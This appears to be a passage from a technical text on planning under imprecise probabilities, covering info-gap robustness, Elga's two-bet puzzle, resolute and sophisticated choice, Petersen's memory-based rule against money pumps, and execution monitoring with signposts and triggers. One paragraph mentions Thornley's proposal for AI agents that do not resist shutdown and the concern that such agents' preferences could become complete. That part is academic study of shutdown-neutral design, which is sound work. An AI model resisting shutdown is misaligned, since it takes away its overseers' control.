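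Its most persistent critic, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, objects that the radius measures robustness only near an estimate that may be very poor under severe uncertainty. Suppose a farmer's best guess for next year's rainfall is 500 millimetres, though it could be anything from 0 to 2,000. One seed grows well with 400 to 600 millimetres and another with 450 to 2,000. The first has a radius of 100 and the second 50, so the first is the better choice under info-gap theory, even though it fails over nine tenths of the possible range.

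Robustness also depends heavily on the reference model in the five-action example. With (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) as the reference and a target of 5, $a_2$ has a radius of 0.09 and $a_1$ fails immediately. With (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), another distribution from the same credal set, $a_1$ has a radius of 0.13 and $a_2$ fails.

A defender can reply that the estimate usually carries some information. If rainfall in the region is rarely far from 500 millimetres, the farmer should worry more about a year with 440 than about one with 1,900, and the first seed is the better choice. This is a good reply when the farmer has records showing that pattern, but then the uncertainty is less severe than assumed in the theory. If the estimate is little better than a guess, the farmer has no reason to care about distance from it. A planner can check how much the choice of reference model matters by repeating the calculation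 from several that the evidence supports. For $a_3$ and a target of 5, the radius is 1 from every such model.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a version of worst-case analysis, not a new approach to uncertainty. Ben-Haim answers that worst-case analysis requires knowing how bad things can get, and his method does not. Sniedovich is right mathematically, at least for the radius. A plan meets a target at distance $\varepsilon$ exactly when its worst value within that distance is at least the target. A planner can fix the distance and look for the best worst case, or fix the target and look for the largest distance, but both methods use the same curves. Ben-Haim's version has a practical advantage, because people often find it easier to say what result they need than how wrong their model could be.

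### Shares and the return of probability

The second seed does well across about 78 per cent of the range of rainfall, but that figure gives equal weight to every amount of rain between 0 and 2,000 millimetres, as if all were equally likely. The farmer wanted to avoid probabilities, but using this figure means assuming a probability distribution without evidence for it.

The share of sampled scenarios in which a plan succeeds also depends on the ranges assumed. In the car example, the slow plan's success rate falls from nearly 1 to about 0.1 when the assumed error grows from 1 to 10 per cent, although the plan and the car are unchanged. The share is a legitimate estimate of how often the plan will succeed if the scenarios are a fair sample of past conditions and the future resembles the past, but it partly reflects the planner's choice if the planner simply chose the ranges. Plans tested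 on the same scenarios can still be compared, though a different sample might reverse their ranking.

The share of the credal set has this problem in a milder form, because measuring by area gives equal areas equal weight. The planner could just as reasonably describe the set by the probability of the first state and the second state's portion of the remainder. This changes the shares for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ from 22, 70 and 8 per cent to about 24, 67 and 8. The order stays the same here, and repeating the calculation with another description is a quick way to check whether it does.

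For targets, the planner can avoid the problem by calculating the range of probabilities that the credal set allows. In the five-action example, $a_1$ reaches 6 in two of the three states and $a_2$ in only one. As with Denœux's stocks, splitting a state can reverse that order. If the third state were split into three, $a_2$ would reach 6 in three scenarios and $a_1$ in two. The split would not change the range of probabilities. Under the original intervals, the probability of reaching 6 lies between 0.35 and 0.65 for both actions, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer either on this measure.

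## Choosing one plan from the set and staying consistent over time

A planner who has computed the admissible plans and measured their robustness still has to carry one of them out. If several remain, one who takes any admissible action at each step may end up completing a plan they rejected at the start, even if each action is admissible on its own.

### Trading down by permitted steps

This can happen to the walker without a newspaper. The chance of rain lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the walker cannot rank taking the waterproof against leaving it. Suppose the walker can also set off without it and come back for it a few minutes later. Whether or not it rains, this plan has 0.5 less utility than taking the waterproof at the start, so maximality and E-admissibility both rule it out.

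A walker who judges each step separately can still follow a plan that is inadmissible as a whole. Leaving the waterproof behind is admissible at the door. Down the road, if the chance of rain is $p$, going back for it is better than walking on by $10p-5.5$. This ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so going back is also admissible. Back at the door, the walker has lost 0.5 and faces the original choice again. Neither rule limits how many times this can happen.

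Suppose an agent prefers A to a worsened A but can compare neither with B. It may then trade A for B and B for the worsened A. This can happen when preferences have gaps, but not when the options are tied. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls a money pump non-forcing when the agent's preferences permit each trade but do not require it. The worst-case guarantee of a set-valued policy limits the loss from such trades, but an agent that starts from a list of whole plans needs another protection.

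### Two bets worth taking together

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a related case with two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent knows about both bets in advance. It decides whether to accept A and then immediately whether to accept B, learning nothing about H in between. It cares only about money and assigns H a range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8.

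| Plan | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Best when the probability of H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only A | −5 | 12.5 | 0.4 or less |
| Accept only B | −7.5 | 10 | 0.6 or more |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | never |

Each bet on its own could have a positive or a negative expected value, so the agent may refuse either. But refusing both brings nothing, while accepting both brings 5 for certain. Refusing the first bet makes sense if the probability of H is at least 0.6, and refusing the second makes sense if it is at most 0.4, so no single distribution justifies refusing both. If the agent applies maximality or E-admissibility to whole plans, it rules out refusing both bets and keeps the other three plans.

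Elga thinks that any perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets, as an agent with an exact probability always does. He finds no acceptable rule that would make an agent with a range of probabilities do the same, and concludes that rational degrees of belief must be exact. According to Elga, Levi instead accepted that a rational agent may use different distributions for the two decisions.

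Elga considers several remedies. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. It would then pay up to exactly 45 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true, but the range was meant to avoid such precision. Or the range could narrow after each choice, so that refusing Bet A leaves only probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. But then someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, although choosing a poncho is no evidence about the weather.

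The remedy closest to planning is to decide on a whole plan and keep to it. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she considers Bet B after refusing Bet A. In the other, she considers Bet B but was never offered Bet A. Her beliefs and the possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same in both situations, so Elga argues that rationality cannot require her to accept Bet B in one and allow her to refuse it in the other. He sees no reason for her to keep to a plan if she loses nothing she cares about by breaking it.

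*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) withdrew part of the argument, because an agent that uses Gamma-maximin and looks ahead accepts both bets. If it has accepted A, adding B replaces a worst case of −5 with a certain gain of 5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B, whose worst case is −7.5. Foreseeing this, it compares a gain of 5 from accepting A with 0 from refusing it, and accepts A. However, Gamma-maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

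Others rejected the conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also holds that Elga has not established his claim. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers an acceptable rule that handles the two bets, but also constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for imprecise agents to escape.

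The Sally case is less damaging for a planner than it looks, because it concerns what a person must do at the second offer, when the sure gain of 5 is no longer available. A planner chooses a procedure before the first offer, and a planner whose procedure keeps a record of earlier choices never refuses both bets. This works only for offers the planner foresaw. If Bet B comes as a surprise, none of the plans included accepting both bets, so refusing both violates no plan.

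### Three ways to treat later choices

Decision theorists distinguish several norms for an agent that makes a sequence of choices. As Kikuti and colleagues define them, a myopic agent chooses at each point without considering what it will choose later. A consequentialist agent, also called sophisticated, predicts its later choices and picks the best of the plans it expects to carry out. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even if another action later looks better.

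The norms diverge under Gamma-maximin in a tree that Kikuti and colleagues adapt from Seidenfeld. A simplified version uses an event with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 and a fair coin independent of the event. The agent can take a sure payment of 0.4 or a bet. One possible bet, the matching bet, pays 1 if the coin lands heads and the event occurs, or if it lands tails and the event does not. Choosing before the toss costs 0.4, and waiting to see the coin costs 0.35.

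Before the toss, the matching bet is the same as the earlier lottery between a bet on the event and a bet against it, so it is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of the event. Once the coin has landed, only one of the two bets remains, whose lower expectation is 0.25, and the agent takes the sure payment instead.

| Norm | What the agent does | Lower expectation after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Waits because the matching bet looks best, then takes the sure payment | 0.05 |
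| Consequentialist | Takes the matching bet before the toss | 0.10 |
| Resolute | Waits and takes the matching bet | 0.15 |

The consequentialist agent ends up with the same bet as the resolute agent but pays 0.05 more to avoid seeing the coin before it chooses.

Kikuti and colleagues nevertheless adopt the consequentialist norm. A resolute agent has to compare every plan at the start, which may be more than it can compute. It may also act against its local preferences, so an observer cannot learn those preferences from its choices.

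Maximality causes less conflict between the norms. After either toss, continuing with the matching bet is still admissible, because no alternative is better across the whole range of probabilities. The property behind the backward induction theorem guarantees this whenever all the lower probabilities are positive. An agent that follows a maximal plan therefore never has to take an action that maximality rejects when the time comes. But maximality also leaves the agent free to drift into a worse plan, as the walker did.

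### Cooperation between successive selves

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, doubts that people can always keep to a plan that no longer looks best to them, so he looks for something between full resoluteness and none. He treats the agent at each decision point as a separate self and asks how much the later selves would have to concede to avoid a dominated plan, meaning one that another plan matches or beats whatever happens.

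The smallest commitment is to avoid any decision that isn't part of an undominated plan. Jaffray shows that this prevents money pumps and paying to avoid information. In the simplified Seidenfeld tree, it rules out choosing before the toss, because every option costs 0.05 less afterwards. But the agent then sees the coin, takes the sure payment and ends up with 0.05. That plan is undominated because the matching bet can lose, but its lower expectation is only half that of the consequentialist's plan. In another tree, Jaffray finds that the agent's selves at different times can still combine decisions from different undominated plans into a dominated one.

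With unlimited cooperation, the agent first finds several whole plans, each best under some probability distribution. It then works backwards through the tree. Each self picks the partial plan it likes best, but only from those that belong to one of these whole plans, so the final plan is undominated.

Limited cooperation limits how much each self will give up compared with the best partial plan it knows the later selves would carry out. After the coin toss, keeping to the matching bet means accepting a lower expectation of 0.25 instead of 0.4, so the agent will do it only if it tolerates a loss of 0.15. If the limit is too low, every plan on the list may be unacceptable to at least one self, and the procedure fails. Before relying on a plan, a planner can use the required loss to judge how strong a commitment it needs.

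Consequentialist choice can be described without referring to multiple selves. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, does so through the preferences of one agent at the start. His example is an urn with 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent wins 1 if the ball drawn is green. Otherwise it learns that the ball is not green and bets on amber or blue, again to win 1.

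Under Gamma-maximin, planning to bet on blue is worth 2/3 at the start, because it wins on all 60 blue and green balls, while planning to bet on amber is worth only 1/3. But once the agent knows that the ball is not green, the probability of amber is at least 1/3 and that of blue may be zero, so the agent switches to amber. If it foresees this, it values a free choice at 1/3, the same as being restricted to amber, but would value being restricted to blue at 2/3. We can tell from these valuations that the agent expects to switch, without assuming a second self.

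### Equal options and incomparable ones

Petersen's remedy for drift builds on a rule by the philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who replied to Elga). *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) is about preferences that are both incomplete and intransitive. Bradley imagines a teacher who can place her students' marks only within ranges.

| Student | Maths | English |
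|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as showing no clear difference. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked.

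When the choice is among all three, maximality keeps Ann and Carol, since nobody ranks above either. Bradley thinks Carol should be removed too, because she ranks equally with Bob, who ranks below Ann. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, first removes every option that ranks below another. It then removes any option that ranks equally with a removed one, and repeats this second step until nothing changes.

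Bradley proves that, for a finite set of options, the rule always permits at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no chain of weak preferences leads from an option back to itself through a strict preference. He also proves that Strong Maximality and ordinary maximality agree whenever preferences are transitive. Preferences based on expected utility across a credal set are transitive, so the refinement makes no difference for most of the plans in the earlier examples.

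Neither rule prevents the walker's extra trips. When the choice is between walking on and going back, the rules allow both. They would exclude going back only if taking the waterproof from the start were also an option, and by then it no longer is.

### Remembering what earlier choices ruled out

Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent also remembers how plans compared earlier. At each decision point, the agent keeps the available plans that Strong Maximality accepts. If several remain, it avoids any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. The walker who has set out without the waterproof remembers that going back for it was worse than taking it in the first place, and walks on. After refusing Bet A, Elga's agent remembers that refusing both bets was worse than accepting both, and accepts Bet B.

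In both cases the agent uses its memory only to choose among options that its preferences left open, so it never has to take an action it likes less than an available alternative. The resolute Gamma-maximin agent in Seidenfeld's tree, by contrast, had to turn down a payment it preferred to accept.

A planner with a short list of plans can get the same effect by crossing out the plans that each choice rules out. Elga's agent starts with three plans. If it accepts Bet A, two remain and Bet B is optional. If it refuses Bet A, only one remains, and that plan includes Bet B. Anyone who takes over partway through needs the list, or the history needed to rebuild it, because they can't tell from the current options alone which ones would complete a rejected plan.

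Petersen proves that this memory is enough under several norms. In each case the agent's preferences must be Suzumura consistent.

- Under certainty, even a myopic agent without the memory cannot be forced through a money pump, although it may still drift into one.
- An agent that looks ahead and makes a new plan at every step, which Petersen calls naive, reaches only outcomes that were acceptable at the start. This also holds under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
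- A sophisticated agent needs no such condition. If it cannot rank two later choices, it solves the earlier problem once for each and compares the solutions. Strong Maximality without the memory is not enough for this agent.

A resolute agent avoids dominated plans by keeping to its original choice. Petersen proves that incomplete preferences need not lead to sure losses, but simplifies the proofs by assuming that the agent has exact probabilities and that its preferences are incomplete because of how it values outcomes. A planner whose preferences are incomplete because it uses a credal set has to rely instead on the backward induction results for maximality and E-admissibility.

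### Acting as if preferences were complete

After refusing Bet A, Elga's agent must accept Bet B, just like someone who had always put the probability of H at 0.6 or more. An agent with this kind of memory may therefore gradually turn into one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters to him because he wants to support Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI agents that do not resist being shut down, and the proposal relies on such agents lacking a preference between certain outcomes.

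Petersen replies using Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require and the choice the agent actually makes. If a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare hay with water, its preferences permit it to walk towards either. An observer who sees it set off towards the hay can predict that it will end up there, but this does not show that it preferred the hay, because the same mule might walk to the water if it were in the same position tomorrow.

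This argument assumes that the agent knew the whole tree when it chose. Petersen proves a result for agents that meet options they had never considered, though only for trees without chance events. None of the gaps in such an agent's preferences close unless new options appear. When new options do appear, some gaps may close in practice, but the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many, and some sets of options always remain unranked.

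A critic can answer that the initial choice is the problem. If the agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, someone who needs the agent to stay neutral later gains little from knowing that it could have picked another plan. The reply about the mule does not remove this difficulty, and Thornley's proposal needs further conditions on how the agent chooses. The difficulty hardly arises for most planning, because people usually want an agent to follow its plan consistently once it has begun.

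### Ways to pick

An agent that picks at random should pick a whole plan. If Elga's agent tosses a coin at each offer, it refuses both bets a quarter of the time. Even a random choice among the three admissible plans is a poor idea here. With equal chances, its expected value is

$$\frac{5+(15-25p)+(25p-10)}{3}=\frac{10}{3}$$

for every probability $p$ of H, which is less than the certain 5 from accepting both bets. A planner who intends to pick at random should therefore add the lottery to the list and test it against the plans it is drawn from.

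The planner can also use a second criterion to choose among the admissible plans, as in Levi's theory, which applies further conditions after E-admissibility. In Elga's example, highest lower expectation and lowest maximum regret both select accepting both bets. The maximum regret is 7.5 for accepting both, 15 for accepting only A, and 20 for accepting only B. These two criteria disagreed in the five-action example, so the planner has to be able to justify the one it uses. It should also apply the criterion once, to whole plans, because an agent that reapplies lower expectation at every step will reverse itself after the coin toss in Seidenfeld's tree.

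Another approach is to take the first action that keeps the most admissible plans available. Elga's agent would accept Bet A, because two plans then remain instead of one. This approach makes most sense when the agent expects to learn something before its next choice. Elga's agent learns nothing between the two offers, so the extra plan has no value of this kind. Counting plans can also be misleading, because trivial variations of one plan can outnumber several plans that really differ. And if the agent will later choose badly by its present standards, more options can make it worse off. Siniscalchi's agent, for example, would do better if someone removed the option of betting on amber.

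The planner can also ask a person to choose. This works well when the plans differ in something the model omits, such as side effects that matter to a patient. It helps less when nobody knows the chance of rain, because the person then has to make the same arbitrary choice as the planner. Asking people can also lead to the double refusal. Suppose a firm asks one manager about Bet A and another about Bet B. The first refuses because she thinks H is likely, and the second refuses because he thinks it is unlikely. Both answers are sensible, but the firm has given up a certain gain of 5. Telling the second manager about the first refusal is too late to recover the money, so the firm has to show both managers the whole plans before anyone answers the first offer.

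## What to monitor while the plan is carried out

A planner chooses a plan using a model built before the first step. During execution, roads can close, prices can change, and the people carrying out the plan can make their own choices. A planner with an admissible set has more to monitor than one with a single plan, because the other plans are possible replacements and can also fail or expire.

| What to watch | Test | Response if the test fails | How failure shows |
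|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions the plan needs | Is every condition for the remaining steps likely enough to hold? | Switch to the best alternative from here | A check finds the problem, or an action doesn't work |
| Fit with the credal set | Does any distribution in the set make the observations reasonably likely? | Widen or rebuild the set and compute the plans again | A run of results that every distribution makes very unlikely |
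| Admissibility | Does the rest of the plan pass its test with the updated set? | Switch to a plan that passes | A rival is now better under every distribution, or the plan falls outside the slack |
| Slack spent | Is the total loss from choices so far within the limit? | Allow only the best actions from now on | Often no visible sign, because each choice looks harmless |
| Remaining alternatives | Which admissible plans can the planner still start, and until when? | Decide before the last good one expires | Nothing goes wrong until someone needs the alternative |

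### When a check is worth its cost

A precondition is something that must be true for an action to work, such as an open road. Checking every precondition all the time can cost more than it saves, while waiting for something to go wrong may mean finding the traffic jam by driving into it. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, gives the example of a route from A to C through B, where the road from B to C may close. If a check is always right, making it at B is worth

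$$p\,(v_B-v_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the road has closed by then, $v_B$ is the value of the best detour from B, and $v_{\text{fail}}$ is the value of finding the closure the hard way. The check pays if this exceeds its cost.

The driver could also check at A, where the detour may be better. But a driver who would otherwise check at B gains only the difference between the two detours. A check at A also misses later closures, and a jam reported then may clear before the driver reaches it. Because each check affects the value of the others, Boutilier treats the whole problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner cannot see the true state and so works with probabilities. Before each step, the planner decides what to check, updates the probabilities, and then continues or switches to an alternative.

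In one of Boutilier's test problems, a plan with three steps is worth 20 if it succeeds. The best alternative is worth 12 before the first step, 8 before the second and 4 before the third. Attempting the third step after its precondition has failed is worth 2. If the planner initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to this precondition having already failed, a perfect check would gain 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1, which is more than the 0.7 subtracted for checking.

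The checks in this problem are not perfect. They miss 30 per cent of failures and report a failure 10 per cent of the time when there is none. After a report of failure, the chance that the precondition has really failed is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.09), or about 0.44. Continuing is then worth about 12.1, still slightly more than the alternative. The planner would continue whatever the check reported, so the check is worth nothing. It starts to cover its cost only when the initial chance of failure is above about 0.19. (These figures ignore later checks and other failures.)

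Boutilier's exact method took 2.7 hours to solve this problem on a 550-megahertz computer, and it had not solved another three-step problem after 21 hours. A faster method solves a separate problem for each precondition and combines the answers, abandoning the plan if any of the separate solutions would. It took about 6 seconds, and over 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities its plans were on average within 5 per cent of the best value, and at worst about 17 per cent below it. All its decisions were optimal when every precondition had at least a 0.9 chance of holding. These results are encouraging, but Boutilier could compare the method with the optimum on only one problem. The method also assumes that preconditions fail independently, which would be wrong if one storm could close several roads.

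Not every unexpected change during execution requires a response. If a van driver can load three parcels in any order, finding one already loaded does not spoil the plan. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011) work backwards from the goal to find the conditions under which a partially ordered plan can still succeed. Their monitor can also switch between orderings as the situation changes. A plan with few ordering constraints can continue in up to exponentially more states than one with a fixed order.

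### A schedule that gives early warning

Timing can be a precondition too. A simple temporal network is a set of events with a minimum or maximum gap between some pairs of them. Suppose B must follow A by 5 to 10 minutes, C must follow B by 5 to 10 minutes, and C must come within 16 minutes of A. If A happens at minute 0, the constraints are

$$5\le B\le10,\qquad 5\le C-B\le10,\qquad C\le16.$$

The network represents a set of schedules. If B happens at minute $t$, C can happen at any time from $t+5$ to the earlier of $t+10$ and 16.

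| B happens at minute | Earliest time for C | Latest time for C | Window for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 11 | 16 | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 15 | 16 | 1 minute |

A computer finds these limits by combining constraints. For example, C must come by minute 16 and at least 5 minutes after B, so B must come by minute 11, although the original limit of 10 is stricter. In larger networks, a shortest-path algorithm finds all the implied limits and detects any contradiction. After each event, the monitor enters the actual time and repeats the calculation.

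If B happens at minute 10, no constraint is broken, so a monitor that checks only for broken constraints gives no warning. One that recalculates the limits shows that C has only a minute left. It can warn even earlier, because if B has not happened by minute 8, the window for C is at most 3 minutes. A crew that needs 3 minutes of leeway should therefore treat minute 8 as the deadline for B. According to *Towards predictive execution monitoring in BDI recipes*, many systems that control robots watch only the current steps, so they detect a predictable failure of a later step at the last possible moment.

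Monitoring also depends on which times the planner controls. Suppose C is the end of a chemical reaction that starts at B and takes between 5 and 10 minutes, and nobody can control its duration. B must now happen by minute 6, because a reaction that starts at minute 7 might finish at minute 17. The constraints are the same, but the safe window for B has shrunk from 5 minutes to 1.

### Slack and closing alternatives

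When decisions repeat, a planner can track slack by adding up the loss from each choice. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken, the running total is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The average of this sum over everything that might happen equals the plan's total loss compared with the best plan. In the earlier waiting example, a limit of 5 on this total rules out the sixth wait.

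Only choices count towards this total. Giving a patient the best treatment uses none of the slack, even if the patient does not recover. Comparing actual results with expected ones instead would make bad luck look like bad decisions.

Slack defined by cost needs similar care because the limit can change with prices. On the island, the equal split of wind and solar cost 105, exactly at the 5 per cent limit. If every price rises by 2 per cent before construction, both the split's cost and the limit rise to 107.1, so the plan still qualifies. If only solar rises by 2 per cent, the split costs 106.1 but the limit stays at 105, so the plan no longer qualifies. A planner who watches only the chosen plan's budget would wrongly raise the alarm when all prices rise, because that overrun is larger.

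Alternatives can also disappear while the chosen plan is going well. The German industrial site planned to install boilers that burn gas or hydrogen and to keep its gas connection. If the operator gave up that connection to save money while the boilers were running on hydrogen, production would not change, but the site could no longer fall back on gas. The record of plans that earlier choices ruled out should therefore also give the latest date each remaining plan can start.

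These dates help the planner decide when to check. In Boutilier's problem, the alternative loses 4 in value at each step, so finding a failure one step earlier saves 4. Boutilier suggests that planners of long projects concentrate their checks on the points after which abandoning the plan would lose a lot of value.

### Whether the observations still fit

The usual way to update a credal set is to update each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. This does not test whether the original set was right.

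For example, suppose the walker believes it rains each day with the same unknown chance, between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the days are independent. It then rains on 25 of the next 30 days. Even if the chance were 0.6, the probability of at least 25 rainy days would be only about 0.006. Yet updating leaves the range for tomorrow at 0.4 to 0.6, because under each distribution in the set, tomorrow's weather is independent of the past month's.

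The planner needs to test the set separately, and can do so by calculating the highest probability that any distribution in it gives to a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the planner can rebuild the set. Repeating the test increases the risk of a false alarm. With a threshold of 1 per cent and a new test each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years could reach 45 per cent. Passing the test may also be weak evidence for the set, since no amount of rain could have contradicted a range of 0 to 1.

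The planner should also test whether the rest of the plan is still admissible. When all lower probabilities are positive, no event in the model can make a maximal or E-admissible plan inadmissible, so if such a plan later fails the test, something outside the original model has changed. The planner may have rebuilt the credal set, or a new option may have appeared. The robustness radius indicates how far the credal set can be revised with the plan still admissible. Under Gamma-maximin, the choice of plan can reverse without any change outside the model, so a reversal is not a sign that the model was wrong.

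Many surprises leave the best plan unchanged. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, point out that planners usually respond to a discrepancy by making a new plan, often unnecessarily. They test whether the current plan is still optimal, and in *Monitoring Policy Execution* they extend this test to policies in Markov decision processes. A planner with an admissible set can tolerate more surprises, because a plan that is no longer optimal may still be within the slack.

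### Signposts and triggers

Long-term plans for floods and climate change often include monitoring rules. An adaptive policy pathway is a sequence of actions in which each new action begins when the previous one can no longer meet the objective. Planners watch a quantity called a signpost, and they must review or change the plan when it reaches a value called the trigger.

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, propose four criteria for signposts. Each signpost should be relevant, meaning it tracks the condition on which the plan depends, and observable, meaning the available data can reveal its true value. Together, the signposts should cover every critical uncertainty, and there should be as few of them as possible.

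They tested these criteria on flood protection for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The policy was hypothetical, but they applied it to real data on the Niger River from 1985 to 2013. The levees in the example can hold back 2,000 cubic metres of water per second, and the policy allows a flood no more than once in 25 years on average. If the risk rises above that, the city builds higher levees that can hold back 2,700.

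The model describes each year's highest flow with a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for extreme events. The parameter $\mu$ sets the general level of the flows, and $\sigma$ sets how much they vary. The flow that the river exceeds once in 25 years on average is about $\mu+3.2\sigma$, so the levees are too low when that flow is above 2,000.

Raso and colleagues compared two signposts:

- The average of the yearly maximum flows over 15 years is fairly steady, but it hardly reacts to changes in variability. Its expected value is $\mu+0.58\sigma$.
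- The highest flow in 25 years reacts to both parameters. It is much noisier, because it depends on a single year.

The average also has no single correct trigger. The levees become inadequate when it reaches about 1,607 if $\sigma$ is 150, but about 1,476 if $\sigma$ is 200. Raso and colleagues therefore used a range of triggers. The average began to rise in 1997 and passed the highest trigger in 2012. The 25-year maximum stayed below its lowest trigger until 2010 and had clearly exceeded its triggers by 2012. They concluded that the average could serve as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation.

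A monitoring system can give a false alarm, which would lead Niamey to raise its levees unnecessarily, or miss a signal, which would leave the city exposed. Raso and colleagues discuss both mistakes and give 90 per cent uncertainty bands for the signposts, but they do not calculate how often either mistake would occur, which the one historical record they used cannot show.

Suppose the city uses a simpler trigger and acts if any flow in the past 25 years exceeded 2,000. If the true risk of such a flow is only 1 in 50 a year, there is a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the true risk is 1 in 10, there is a 7 per cent chance that no such flow occurs and the city misses the danger. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more missed dangers.

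For a Dutch dam, the Afsluitdijk, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, do calculate both error rates. If $S$ is the signpost and $S_T$ the trigger, they are

$$P(S\ge S_T\mid\text{current conditions})\quad\text{and}\quad P(S<S_T\mid\text{tipping point}),$$

where the tipping point is the set of conditions in which the dam no longer gives enough protection. The average rate of sea-level rise over ten years detected faster sea-level rise with very little error, but it could barely detect stronger storm surges. The average of the yearly maximum water levels over 20 years detected both. Its total cost of errors was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which condition had changed.

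That calculation adds the expected loss from a false alarm to the expected loss from a missed signal, which treats change and no change in conditions as equally likely. If change is unlikely, a higher trigger would reduce the average loss. The planner could get a range of triggers by repeating the calculation for each probability of change that the evidence allows.

The 20-year average could not reliably detect when the risk had fallen enough to allow a smaller dike with more room for nature. Adding four nearby measuring stations helped, but the calculation probably overstates the improvement because it treats the stations as independent, even though one storm can raise the water at all of them.

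Long averages also react slowly. After a sudden change, a 20-year average takes ten years to move halfway to its new level, and engineers then need time to build, so the trigger has to allow for both delays. In *Using Robust Decision Making to support the development of Dynamic Adaptive Policy*, Smits (2024) found signposts for a wastewater plant in New Zealand by looking for the conditions in which the plant failed in simulations, but did not take timing into account. In ecosystem management, the trigger may depend on the management response as well as on the environment. In *RAD (Resist-Accept-Direct) switch points and triggers for adaptation planning*, Lynch, Ashander and colleagues (2025) describe managers who first resist a change and later find that resistance is too expensive or no longer works.

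### When an observation makes the range wider

With a credal set, an observation can widen the range for a probability whatever the result, even though people usually expect observations to reduce uncertainty. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

Seidenfeld's tree includes a fair coin and an independent event whose probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. The chance of heads is exactly 0.5 until an observer reports only whether the coin and the event "match", which means either heads and the event happened, or tails and it did not. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the event happened, so the chance of heads is now between 0.25 and 0.75. If they do not match, the coin landed heads exactly when the event did not happen, which gives the same range, so either report makes the chance of heads less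 precise.

This has the same effect on decisions as seeing the coin did in that tree. After either report, a planner who applies Gamma-maximin again trades a bet on heads for a sure payment of 0.4.

A range that widens after an observation does not always mean the credal set was wrong. The planner can calculate in advance how each possible result of an observation would change the ranges that matter. If every result would widen them, the planner can skip the observation or commit to the bet beforehand.

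### Deciding what to measure

Boutilier's model requires an exact probability of failure. When the evidence supports only a credal set, the value of a measurement can differ between distributions in the set. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes two ways of reporting that value. One is to calculate the ordinary value of information under each distribution and report the range. The other is to report the gain for someone who follows a particular decision rule, such as Gamma-maximin.

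The walker's newspaper shows how to use the range. With a contamination of 0.1, its information is worth between 0.58 and 1.33, depending on the distribution. These are the same two prices between which E-admissibility allowed both buying and not buying. The match holds for any measurement with a fixed cost, because buying is best under some distribution exactly when the information is worth at least its price there. (Iskandar does not develop a single value of information for E-admissibility or maximality.)

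The extreme distributions in the walker's credal set give values of only 0.58 or 1.08, while the maximum of 1.33 occurs at a mixture of two of them. Iskandar proves that for perfect information, which removes all the uncertainty, the lowest value always occurs at an extreme distribution but the highest may not. For partial information, neither value is certain to occur at an extreme distribution.

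Iskandar's main example compares standard care during chemotherapy with a treatment that reduces side effects. Different sources of evidence give 12 distributions, and the credal set also includes their weighted averages.

| Basis for the calculation | Value of perfect information per patient |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | £329 |
| Lowest value in the credal set | £84 |
| Highest value among the 12 distributions | £349 |
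| Highest value in the credal set | £514 |
| Gamma-maximin | £189 |

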